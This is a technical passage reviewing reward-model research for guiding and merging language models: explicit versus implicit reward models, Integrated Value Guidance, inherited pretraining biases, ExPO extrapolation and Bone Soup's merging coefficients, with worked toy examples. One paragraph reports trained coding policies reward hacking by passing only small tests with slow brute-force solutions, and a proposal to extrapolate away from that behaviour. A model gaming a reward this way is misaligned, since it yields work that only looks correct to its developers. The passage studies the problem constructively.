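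The RewardMATH models support the theory most clearly. Explicit and implicit models were both nearly perfect on math from the same source as their training data, but the implicit models' accuracy fell almost to chance on math from another source.

The UltraFeedback results are harder to interpret. The explicit models were more accurate on the altered answers, but they lost 8.7 points of accuracy there, compared with 4.4 for the implicit models. The implicit models were already less accurate on the unaltered test answers. Razin and colleagues argue that the unaltered answers are a mild token shift, since they resemble the training answers in meaning but use different words. This explanation fits the theory but also makes the theory harder to refute.

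On math and code, the implicit models trained on conversations were ahead by almost 10 points. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. The result matters to developers because a value model often has to guide answers on subjects its training data didn't cover, and the supposedly weaker implicit models did better there.

After correction for differences in scale, explicit models also put a larger gap between the two answers in a pair (1.01 standard deviations compared with 0.81 on the UltraFeedback test set). Earlier work by Razin and others links larger gaps to faster progress in reinforcement learning. It's less clear that larger gaps help in guided decoding, where the developer can adjust the guidance strength.

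### Explanations that the experiments ruled out

A popular explanation for the weakness of implicit models was that their task is harder. Their score is a probability, so raising the score of a correct answer requires making the model more likely to write it, and writing a correct answer is often harder than recognising one.

Razin and colleagues show that this reasoning fails. To score every correct answer higher than every wrong one by a margin $\delta$, the tuned policy needs to multiply the reference policy's probability of correct answers by at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. Suppose the reference policy has a one in a trillion chance of solving a problem and $\delta/\beta$ is 5. The tuned policy can then rank every correct answer above every wrong one with only about a 150 in a trillion chance of solving the problem itself, which is far too low for writing solutions.

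They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. After training on 1,000 networks of ten points, implicit models picked the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, and explicit models did so in 98.0%. When prompted to write a route, the implicit models never produced a valid one.

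Two other differences between explicit and implicit reward models failed to explain the gap. An explicit model normally uses only the internal state at the end of the answer, while an implicit one uses the states throughout, some of which might be misleading. But the gap remained when Razin and colleagues trained explicit models on the states after every token, and when they removed the reference policy from the implicit score. Reward models that answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether an answer is good behaved like the explicit ones, although they have no scalar head. The theory predicts this because their verdict depends on the network's representation of the whole answer.

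### From whole answers to next tokens

All of these results concern rankings of finished answers, and Razin and colleagues leave rewards for intermediate steps to later work. A value model for guided decoding instead compares possible next tokens after the same prefix.

Part of the theory carries over directly, because the case with one-word answers is a choice of next token. In that case, a log-ratio may not distinguish a good word from a bad one if neither appeared in the training answers. An implicit value model may also favor the wording in its training data over equally good synonyms. This would often be harmless, but when the steered model phrases things differently, the guidance works against good answers for superficial reasons.

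But this doesn't mean that the regressors in MAGE are safer. The explicit models in Razin and colleagues' experiments take the candidate word as input before scoring it, so they can use what the network learned about that word in pre-training. MAGE's regressor doesn't take the candidate word as input, and its loss adjusts only the value of the word that came next in the training answer. If the lower layers were frozen, training on "yes" and "no" would leave the values of "sure" and "nope" unchanged, and the regressor would learn as little about them as an implicit model does. When all the weights change, the internal states may carry over some of what the regressor has learned, but nothing ensures that the values of similar words move together.

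The advantage of explicit models therefore probably applies to the slower design, in which the network reads each candidate and returns one number, as in Yu and colleagues' value model for math. The closest evidence is the test with explicit models trained on the states after every token, since a value model of this design also scores unfinished text, but Razin and colleagues measured accuracy on whole answers even in that test.

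The training algorithm may also matter. The implicit models in these experiments learned from fixed pairs of answers, as in DPO. The policies in MAGE were trained with PPO, where the policy generates new answers throughout training. It probably samples "sure" and "absolutely" as well as "yes" and gets a reward for each, so fewer likely words go untrained. Razin and colleagues' result is therefore more reason to doubt values read from DPO policies than those read from PPO policies.

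### Using both kinds

Liu and colleagues had already compared the two kinds at both scales when they proposed Integrated Value Guidance in 2024. They trained an implicit value model with DPO and an explicit one by regression, both starting from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. They used these to steer larger versions of GPT-2, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, in writing positive film reviews and summarising Reddit posts. A separate reward model produced all the preference data and also judged the results.

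The experiments tested each kind of value model in two roles: adjusting the probability of every next token, and comparing partial answers every few tokens to keep the best ones. The explicit model was much better at comparing partial answers on both tasks. The implicit model was better at adjusting tokens, where it clearly improved the film reviews while the explicit model had very little effect.

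Integrated Value Guidance uses both an implicit and an explicit model, each in the role that suits it. It changes weak-to-strong search in two ways. The implicit model adjusts the probabilities of every token while the steered model writes its continuations, and the explicit model ranks the candidates at the end of each stretch of text.

On both GPT-2 tasks, the combination did better than either kind of best-of-$N$ sampling, token guidance alone, or a search guided by implicit values alone. These figures are averages over three random seeds, so they are somewhat more reliable than MAGE's. They may still slightly overstate the method's performance, because Liu and colleagues report the best result from four guidance strengths.

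A further test of the method on AlpacaEval 2.0 used implicit values from Tulu, a family of open models. Mistral-7B-Instruct's win rate rose from 19.5% to 26.5%, and the larger Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct's from 25.6% to 33.8%. These models date from 2023, and stronger models may leave less room for improvement.

The result for partial answers fits what Razin and colleagues found later. Two thirty-token candidates may make the same point in different words, and a scorer that responds to meaning should compare them better. The result for single tokens is more surprising because it is the reverse of the humour result in MAGE. One possible reason is that a single word usually changes the expected reward very little. If the true difference between two words is 0.05 and the regressor's errors are around 0.2, its ranking of them is mostly noise. The true differences are larger over a longer stretch, so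 the same errors matter less. MAGE's humour scorer may be an exception, because a classifier trained on jokes could be very sensitive to individual words.

Liu and colleagues didn't merge any value models, but their division of labour would suit merging. A user with several objectives could use one merged policy to adjust tokens and one merged regressor to compare partial answers. The regressor would run only at the end of each stretch, so it would add little computation to the three passes per token that implicit guidance already needs. A developer might therefore be able to run an ensemble of regressors instead, and avoid the loss of accuracy from merging them.

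### Biases from the shared starting model

Choosing between explicit and implicit reward models doesn't help with errors that both have. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (ICLR 2026) reports that both kinds carry over value biases from the pre-trained model they started from.

This is a serious limitation for merging. Models that share a starting model are likely to share its biases, and averaging can't remove a shared error, whatever the preference weights. The planted bias that survived in WARM came from the preference data, whereas an inherited bias comes from pre-training, so new preference labels from a different group of people might not remove it. In MAGE, the steered model and its guides also come from the same pre-trained model, so the guidance may be least likely to correct the steered model where they share a bias.

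To dilute a bias inherited from a pre-trained model, a developer needs an ensemble of scorers built from different pre-trained models. Such an ensemble is awkward to use for guiding every token, because the models may split text into different tokens, but it is easier to use for comparing partial or finished answers, since any scorer can process the text. Scoring the same answers with models from two families is also a simple way to look for inherited biases, because a merged model and the models it was made from may all give similar scores and still be wrong.

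## Extrapolating from a starting model, and whether value regressors can use it

MAGE merges its regressors by plain weighted averaging, but its steered model and its best merged policies also use negative coefficients. Xie and colleagues say regressors can't use this more advanced method because they lack the starting model it needs. If so, a developer who chooses regressors gives up the better way of merging.

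### Continuing in the direction of training

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, looked for a way to improve a preference-optimised policy without training it further. They had noticed that averaging such a policy with its starting model, the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint, usually produces a model of intermediate quality. Perhaps, then, the tuned policy itself lies partway between the starting model and a better policy that nobody has trained. Their method, ExPO, continues along the same line to reach it:

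$$\theta_{\text{ExPO}} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{start}}) = (1+\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \alpha\,\theta_{\text{start}}.$$

If tuning raised a weight from 1.0 to 1.4, ExPO with $\alpha = 0.5$ sets it to 1.6.

A small step of this kind helps if quality was still rising in that direction when training ended. Zheng and colleagues expect this to be common, because the KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting model and the reward signal is often too sparse or noisy for training to reach the best weights.

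They applied ExPO to twelve open models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, which other teams had tuned with DPO or reinforcement learning. An outside reward model helped them choose $\alpha$ from five values between 0.1 and 0.5. Every model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose, by 4.4 points on average, or 2.1 points after correcting for length. InternLM2-20B gained the most before the correction, rising from 36.1% to 46.2%, but its corrected win rate rose only from 24.9% to 27.2%. Part of the improvement therefore came from longer answers, which GPT-4 tends to prefer.

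These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their win rates are mainly of historical interest. Zheng and colleagues ran a controlled experiment that gives better evidence of when extrapolation helps. They tuned one starting model with DPO on different shares of the same preference data, then applied ExPO to each resulting model. The table gives the length-corrected win rates.

| Share of the preference data | DPO | DPO + ExPO |
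|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

With extrapolation, the policy trained on 20% of the data did better than the one trained on all of it. The 40% policy gained the least. Zheng and colleagues suspect that it had learned length as a shortcut, since the preferred answers in the dataset average 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277. ExPO amplifies everything that training changed, including mistakes, and even a small $\alpha$ made this policy's answers much longer without a lasting gain in quality.

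### Which pairs of models work

ExPO failed on several other pairs of models. Extrapolating from a pre-trained Mistral model past its instruction-tuned version made the answers worse, probably because supervised fine-tuning doesn't directly optimise for human preference. When the pair was two instruction-tuned models built from different pre-trained models, the extrapolated model could collapse.

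Extrapolation also failed for two successive versions of OpenChat and for two versions of Gemma. The models in each pair share a pre-trained base, but as far as outsiders know, the newer one didn't start from the older one's final weights. Zheng and colleagues suggest that quality along the line between such models may rise to a peak and then fall. Extrapolating past the second model would then lower quality, even if the second model is better than the first.

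So the starting model for ExPO must be the checkpoint from which tuning began, and that tuning must have improved the quality the developer wants more of.

### How Bone Soup chooses its coefficients

ExPO gives a negative coefficient only to the starting model. Bone Soup can also give one to a tuned policy. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, introduced the method before they built MAGE on it. It works like this:

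1. For $n$ objectives, define $n$ mixed rewards. Each one gives a weight of $\beta$ to its main objective and splits the remainder equally among the others.
2. Tune one policy on each mixed reward with PPO, all from the same supervised fine-tuned model.
3. When a user sets preference weights $\mu$, find the merging coefficients $\lambda$ for which the mixed rewards add up to the user's preferences.
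4. Merge the policies with those coefficients.
5. Extrapolate the merged policy past the supervised fine-tuned model with ExPO's formula.

The matrix $B$ holds the reward mixtures, one in each column. For helpfulness, harmlessness and humour with $\beta = 0.6$, step 3 solves

$$B\lambda = \mu, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A user with preference weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 gets coefficients of 0, 0.75 and 0.25. The mostly-helpful policy gets no weight because the other two already provide enough helpfulness. Rewarded Soups is the special case in which each policy learns from a different single reward, so $B$ is the identity matrix and the coefficients equal the preference weights.

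Because $B$ is so regular, each coefficient has a simple formula:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\mu_i - b}{\beta - b}, \qquad b = \frac{1-\beta}{n-1}.$$

Here $b$ is the weight that a policy gives to each of its minor objectives. An objective's coefficient is negative whenever the user's preference weight for it is below $b$. For example, preference weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give coefficients of 1.5, −0.25 and −0.25. With two objectives and $\beta = 0.6$, only preferences between 40:60 and 60:40 avoid a negative coefficient. If the preference weights go from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, eight of the eleven settings produce a negative coefficient.

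Xie and colleagues describe this as an interpretable form of extrapolation. Earlier researchers found negative coefficients by trial and error on validation data, while Bone Soup calculates them from the rewards. This calculation applies only to step 3. For step 5, the team still chose $\alpha$ on validation data, from the same five values that ExPO used.

### The two-weight example in full

The earlier toy model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, shows how the negative coefficients help and where they stop helping. Its rewards are

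$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2 - (y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2 - 4(y+1)^2.$$

For equal preferences, Bone Soup comes much closer to the exact optimum than plain averaging. With $\beta = 0.6$, the two solutions it merges are $(1.8, -0.45)$ for the mixture that favours $r_1$ and $(2.2, -0.71)$ for the other.

Now take a user with preferences of 0.8 and 0.2. The coefficients are 2 and −1, because $2 \times 0.6 - 1 \times 0.4 = 0.8$ and $2 \times 0.4 - 1 \times 0.6 = 0.2$. The merged weights are

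$$2 \times (1.8, -0.45) - (2.2, -0.71) \approx (1.4, -0.19).$$

The exact optimum is $(1.4, 0)$, and plain averaging gives $(1.4, 0.6)$. The user's weighted reward is −2.24 at the optimum, −2.30 with Bone Soup, and −2.82 with plain averaging.

Both methods always get $x$ right in this example, so the comparison depends only on $y$. The table extends the comparison to stronger preferences for $r_1$.

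| Preference for $r_1$ | Exact $y$ | Plain averaging | Bone Soup, $\beta = 0.6$ | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.60 | 0.00 | −0.58 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0.6 | −0.45 | 0.20 | −0.45 | 1, 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.60 | −0.19 | 2, −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.80 | −0.06 | 2.5, −1.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 3, −2 |

Bone Soup is exact at 0.6, where it has a trained policy, and gets worse as it extrapolates farther. By 0.9, plain averaging is slightly closer to the optimum. At 1.0, plain averaging returns the policy trained on $r_1$, which is optimal for this user, while Bone Soup is far from optimal.

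### What the theorem guarantees

Xie and colleagues prove a general result for two objectives. It assumes that each reward has the form

$$r_i(\theta) = r_i(\theta_i) - k_i\,\lVert\theta - \theta_i\rVert^2,$$

so each reward has a single best set of weights $\theta_i$ and falls off equally fast in every direction from it. The two rates $k_1$ and $k_2$ must differ. If they were equal, plain averaging would already be exact. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact optimum of each mixed reward. It includes neither the KL penalty nor the final step past the supervised fine-tuned model.

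Let $m$ be the user's preference weight for the first objective. Under these assumptions, Bone Soup gives a strictly higher reward than plain averaging whenever

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{2\beta^2-2\beta+1}}{2} \;<\; m \;<\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2\beta^2-2\beta+1}}{2}.$$

For $\beta = 0.6$, this range runs from about 0.14 to 0.86. The proof compares how far each merged model is from the best weights. Apart from a factor common to both methods, the distance is $m(1-m)$ for plain averaging and at most $|m(1-m) - \beta(1-\beta)|$ for Bone Soup. Each expression is zero at the preferences for which its method trained policies, which are 0 and 1 for plain averaging and $\beta$ and $1-\beta$ for Bone Soup.

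A larger $\beta$ widens the guaranteed range but shrinks the benefit in the middle, because Bone Soup becomes plain averaging as $\beta$ approaches 1.

The toy example falls outside the theorem because $r_2$ drops four times as fast along $y$ as along $x$. It still behaves much as the theorem predicts, with plain averaging overtaking Bone Soup at a preference of about 0.89. Nobody knows whether the rewards of a real language model, as functions of billions of weights, are close enough to the shape the theorem assumes for it to apply.

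### Bone Soup in practice

The *Bone Soups* experiments include a question-answering task with T5-large, an older Google model, and one reward each for factuality, relevance and completeness. The table gives hypervolumes for each pair of these objectives.

| Method | Factuality–relevance | Completeness–relevance | Factuality–completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
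| Bone Soup, $\beta = 0.6$ | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Bone Soup, $\beta = 0.7$ | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| Bone Soup, $\beta = 0.8$ | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.21 |

Every version of Bone Soup beats Rewarded Soups, and the advantage held up with other random seeds. The choice of $\beta$ matters less. The team picked it using trial runs a fifth of the normal length, which favoured 0.6 for all three pairs, but in the full runs a different $\beta$ came first each time. All eight randomly constructed matrices the team tried also beat Rewarded Soups. The best had an average rank of 4.0 among twelve methods, close to the 3.7 of the version with the selected $\beta$. Mixing the rewards seems to matter more than getting the proportions exactly right.

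Solving for the coefficients is more important. Merging the mixed-reward policies with the user's preference weights as coefficients gave worse results than full Bone Soup on all three pairs and worse than Rewarded Soups on one. Without negative coefficients, the merged policy can't go outside the range of the mixtures. At $\beta = 0.6$, a user who asks for 80:20 gets a policy for 56:44.

The theorem's error terms favour the single-reward policies at the extremes, but in the experiments Bone Soup's extrapolated specialists outperformed them there. Xie and colleagues attribute this to steadier training. PPO with only the factuality reward drifted quickly from the reference policy and reached the drift limit that stops training, while PPO with mixed rewards drifted more slowly and achieved better factuality. Regressors trained by ordinary regression may not share this benefit, because it comes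 from how PPO behaves.

The final step past the supervised fine-tuned model also improved the front for helpfulness and harmlessness. But the plot of this test doesn't show Rewarded Soups with the same step, so it's unclear how much of Bone Soup's lead on that trade-off would remain if both methods used it.

### Later extrapolation between trained policies

A more recent experiment tests negative coefficients on tuned policies directly. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, a team at Meta and two French institutions, trained policies to solve competitive programming problems. Under a loose reward, a program only had to pass small tests, so slow brute-force solutions often succeeded. Under a strict reward, it had to pass every test. The policies started from the same supervised fine-tuned checkpoint and differed only in the reward. The team then combined them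 with

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{loose}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{strict}}.$$

An $\alpha$ above 1 goes past the strict policy and gives the loose one a negative coefficient. As $\alpha$ increased, fewer programs exceeded their time or memory limits but more gave wrong answers. For a 32-billion-parameter model that could run Python, the share of hard problems solved stayed nearly flat for $\alpha$ between −0.5 and 1.5. The share fell at more extreme values, mostly because the model used up its token budget without producing a usable program. The stable range was narrower for a 7-billion-parameter model.

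At $\alpha = 2$, the extrapolated policy's correct programs ran 1.14 times as fast as the strict policy's (95% interval 1.04 to 1.27) on the 141 problems that both solved. To remedy one form of reward hacking, the team proposes training a second policy that shows more of the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolating away from it.

Bone Soup's coefficients of 2 and −1 correspond to $\alpha = 2$ here, which is outside the stable range. This comparison is rough because policies trained on 60:40 and 40:60 mixtures may be closer together than the loose and strict policies, so the same coefficients could move the weights a shorter distance.

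The formula doesn't contain the starting model's weights, but the shared start still matters because it ensures that the two policies differ only by the effect of the reward.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, use "extrapolation" more broadly. They train one DPO policy per value, with a penalty on dependence between the task vectors. They then scale each task vector by a number from 0 to 1 and add the results to the starting model. As in task arithmetic, these numbers can sum to more than one, which gives the starting model a negative coefficient, but the policies' coefficients are never negative.

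No equation in this approach connects a user's preferences to the multipliers, so the developer has to build many candidates, test them on validation data and keep those on the Pareto front. Trying eleven values per multiplier would require 121 candidates for two objectives and about 161,000 for five.

### Why MAGE leaves out regressors

In MAGE, Xie and colleagues merged tuned policies into an implicit value model in two ways, by plain averaging and by the full Bone Soup method.

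| Trade-off | Hypervolume, plain averaging | Hypervolume, Bone Soup | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful–humour | 9.614 | 9.654 | +0.4% |
| Faithful–summary | 2.676 | 2.724 | +1.8% |
| Helpful–harmless | 7.022 | 7.168 | +2.1% |

The gains are small, and the controllability scores didn't change. But a gain of this size can be large relative to the total improvement from guidance. On helpfulness and harmlessness, plain averaging improves on the unguided model by 0.149 and Bone Soup by 0.295, nearly twice as much.

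The comparison can't show which part of Bone Soup helped. Xie and colleagues say that both methods merged the same policies, which had already been trained for the steered model. If so, the policies had learned from mixed rewards, and the version that did poorly on question answering simply averaged them using the user's preference weights. Much of the gain might then come from solving for the right coefficients, and little from the step past the starting model.

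They didn't try Bone Soup on explicit regressors. They argue that the method extrapolates from a supervised fine-tuned model, whereas a regressor has a separate training objective and "lacks a clear 'SFT-tuned model' from which it was derived."

### Does a regressor have a starting model?

This reason doesn't fit easily with the paper's description of its method, which says that any merging technique could ideally be used on value models. The analysis below isn't in the paper, and no experiment has confirmed it.

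The objection applies only to the last step of Bone Soup. Solving $B\lambda = \mu$ requires only the reward mixtures and the user's preferences. A developer could train one regressor to predict 0.6 times the helpfulness reward plus 0.4 times the humour reward, train another on the reverse mixture, and merge them with coefficients of 2 and −1. Training on reward mixtures is simpler for regressors than for policies, because changing a regressor's target takes one line of arithmetic and no reinforcement learning.

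For the last step, a regressor's lower layers do have a starting point, which in MAGE is Llama-2-7B. The difficulty is the output layer. To first order, extrapolating a merged regressor gives

$$V_{\text{extrapolated}} \approx (1+\alpha)\,V_{\text{merged}} - \alpha\,V_{\text{start}},$$

where $V_{\text{start}}$ is what the network would return before any training as a regressor. If the output layer starts with random weights, those values are arbitrary, and subtracting them adds noise.

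A MAGE regressor returns one number per vocabulary token, so a developer could also reuse the language model's output layer, which has the right shape. $V_{\text{start}}$ would then be the starting model's logits, and extrapolation would penalise words for being likely. Suppose "water" has a logit of 5 and "ammonia" a logit of 4. With $\alpha = 0.3$, extrapolation would subtract 1.5 from the score for "water" and 1.2 from the score for "ammonia". This would favour "ammonia" by 0.3 only because it was less likely under the starting model.

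Any of three simple changes would give the regressor a usable starting model. A developer could set the new output layer to zero before training, which makes $V_{\text{start}}$ zero for every token. They could instead extrapolate only the lower layers and leave the merged output layer as it is. Or they could train the output layer first, as WARM does, so that fine-tuning begins from a weak but real predictor.

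### Extrapolation and guidance strength

Even with a good starting model, extrapolation may not improve a regressor much. ExPO relies on training having stopped too early, partly because the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves. Regression has no such penalty. If a regressor has converged and correctly predicts a reward of 2, extrapolating to 3 makes the prediction wrong.

Guided decoding needs only useful gaps between tokens, but the guidance strength already controls their size. When $V_{\text{start}}$ is zero, the extrapolated regressor's contribution to the decoding rule is approximately

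$$\gamma\,V_{\text{extrapolated}} \approx \gamma\,(1+\alpha)\,V_{\text{merged}}.$$

Extrapolating by 0.5 at a guidance strength of 1 therefore has about the same effect as using the original merge at a strength of 1.5. The same holds for an implicit value model, since its log-ratio is zero at the reference policy and grows roughly in proportion to the task vector. Extrapolation is more useful for a policy that generates the text itself, because such a policy has no guidance strength to adjust.

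This might also explain part of the gain from Bone Soup in MAGE. Xie and colleagues chose the guidance strength from 0.1, 0.2, 1, 3 and 5, so the best strength could easily have fallen between two of these. An extrapolated model at a strength of 1 acts as if the strength were somewhat above 1, a setting they did not test with plain averaging.

Extrapolation doesn't necessarily restore what merging loses either. Two regressors could have the same two-layer structure as in the WARM example, with all these weights at zero in the starting model. After merging, a feature that both learned contributes 1, and a feature that only one learned contributes 0.25. Extrapolating by 0.41 doubles both contributions, so the second feature still counts for a quarter as much as the first, compared with half in an ensemble. Doubling the guidance strength would have the same effect.

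### Could mixed rewards help regressors?

The part of Bone Soup that needs no starting model could be more useful for regressors, because they lose so much when merged. On helpfulness and humour, the merged regressor kept only 42% of the ensemble's gain.

The theorem's reason for mixing rewards mostly doesn't apply to value regressors. Plain averaging of policies fails because the two rewards fall off at different rates around their best weights. But suppose a developer trains only a regressor's linear output layer, using the same answers for both objectives. The squared error then has the same curvature for each objective, and the least-squares solution for an average of the two rewards is exactly the average of their separate solutions, so Bone Soup can't improve on plain merging.

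When the lower layers change too, merging causes the error described earlier, which depends on the difference between the two networks' heads multiplied by the difference between their features. Regressors trained on mixed rewards should differ less. With $\beta = 0.6$, their targets differ by only a fifth as much as the original rewards. If the differences in heads and features also shrink to a fifth, their product shrinks to a twenty-fifth. In the earlier example, an equal merge of a helpfulness scorer and a harmlessness scorer scored answer A 0.6 too low. Merging two mixed-reward scorers would reduce that error to about 0.024.

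For other preferences, larger coefficients offset some of this benefit. The error is proportional to $|m(1-m) - \beta(1-\beta)|$, compared with $m(1-m)$ for plain merging, so it follows the same pattern as in the theorem. With $\beta = 0.6$, the error is half that of plain merging at a preference of 0.8, but larger at 0.9.

Large coefficients also amplify training noise. If two regressors have independent errors of the same size, coefficients of 2 and −1 multiply that error by $\sqrt{4+1} \approx 2.2$, while plain merging with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2 multiplies it by about 0.8. A higher $\beta$ would be safer for regressors that train unsteadily, as the faithfulness regressor did in MAGE. At $\beta = 0.8$, a user with preferences of 0.8 and 0.2 gets one trained regressor without any merging.

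All the extrapolation experiments in this section used policies, so there is no direct evidence on regressors. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues' merges of text reward models with a vision model, where task arithmetic worked well on one benchmark with a negative coefficient for the starting model. A new head therefore doesn't rule out arithmetic with a starting model. But no task vector had a multiplier above 1, so the merges never extrapolated a reward model beyond its trained weights.

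A direct test would take fairly little compute: about 44 GPU hours to train two mixed-reward regressors for helpfulness and humour, at MAGE's average of 22 per regressor. The developer could merge them by solving for $\lambda$, then compare the result with a plain merge of the single-reward regressors and with their ensemble, testing each at many closely spaced guidance strengths. Standardising the two rewards before mixing them would keep the larger one from dominating both targets. If the analysis is right, the mixed-reward merge should come closest to the ensemble at balanced preferences and fall behind the plain merge near the extremes.
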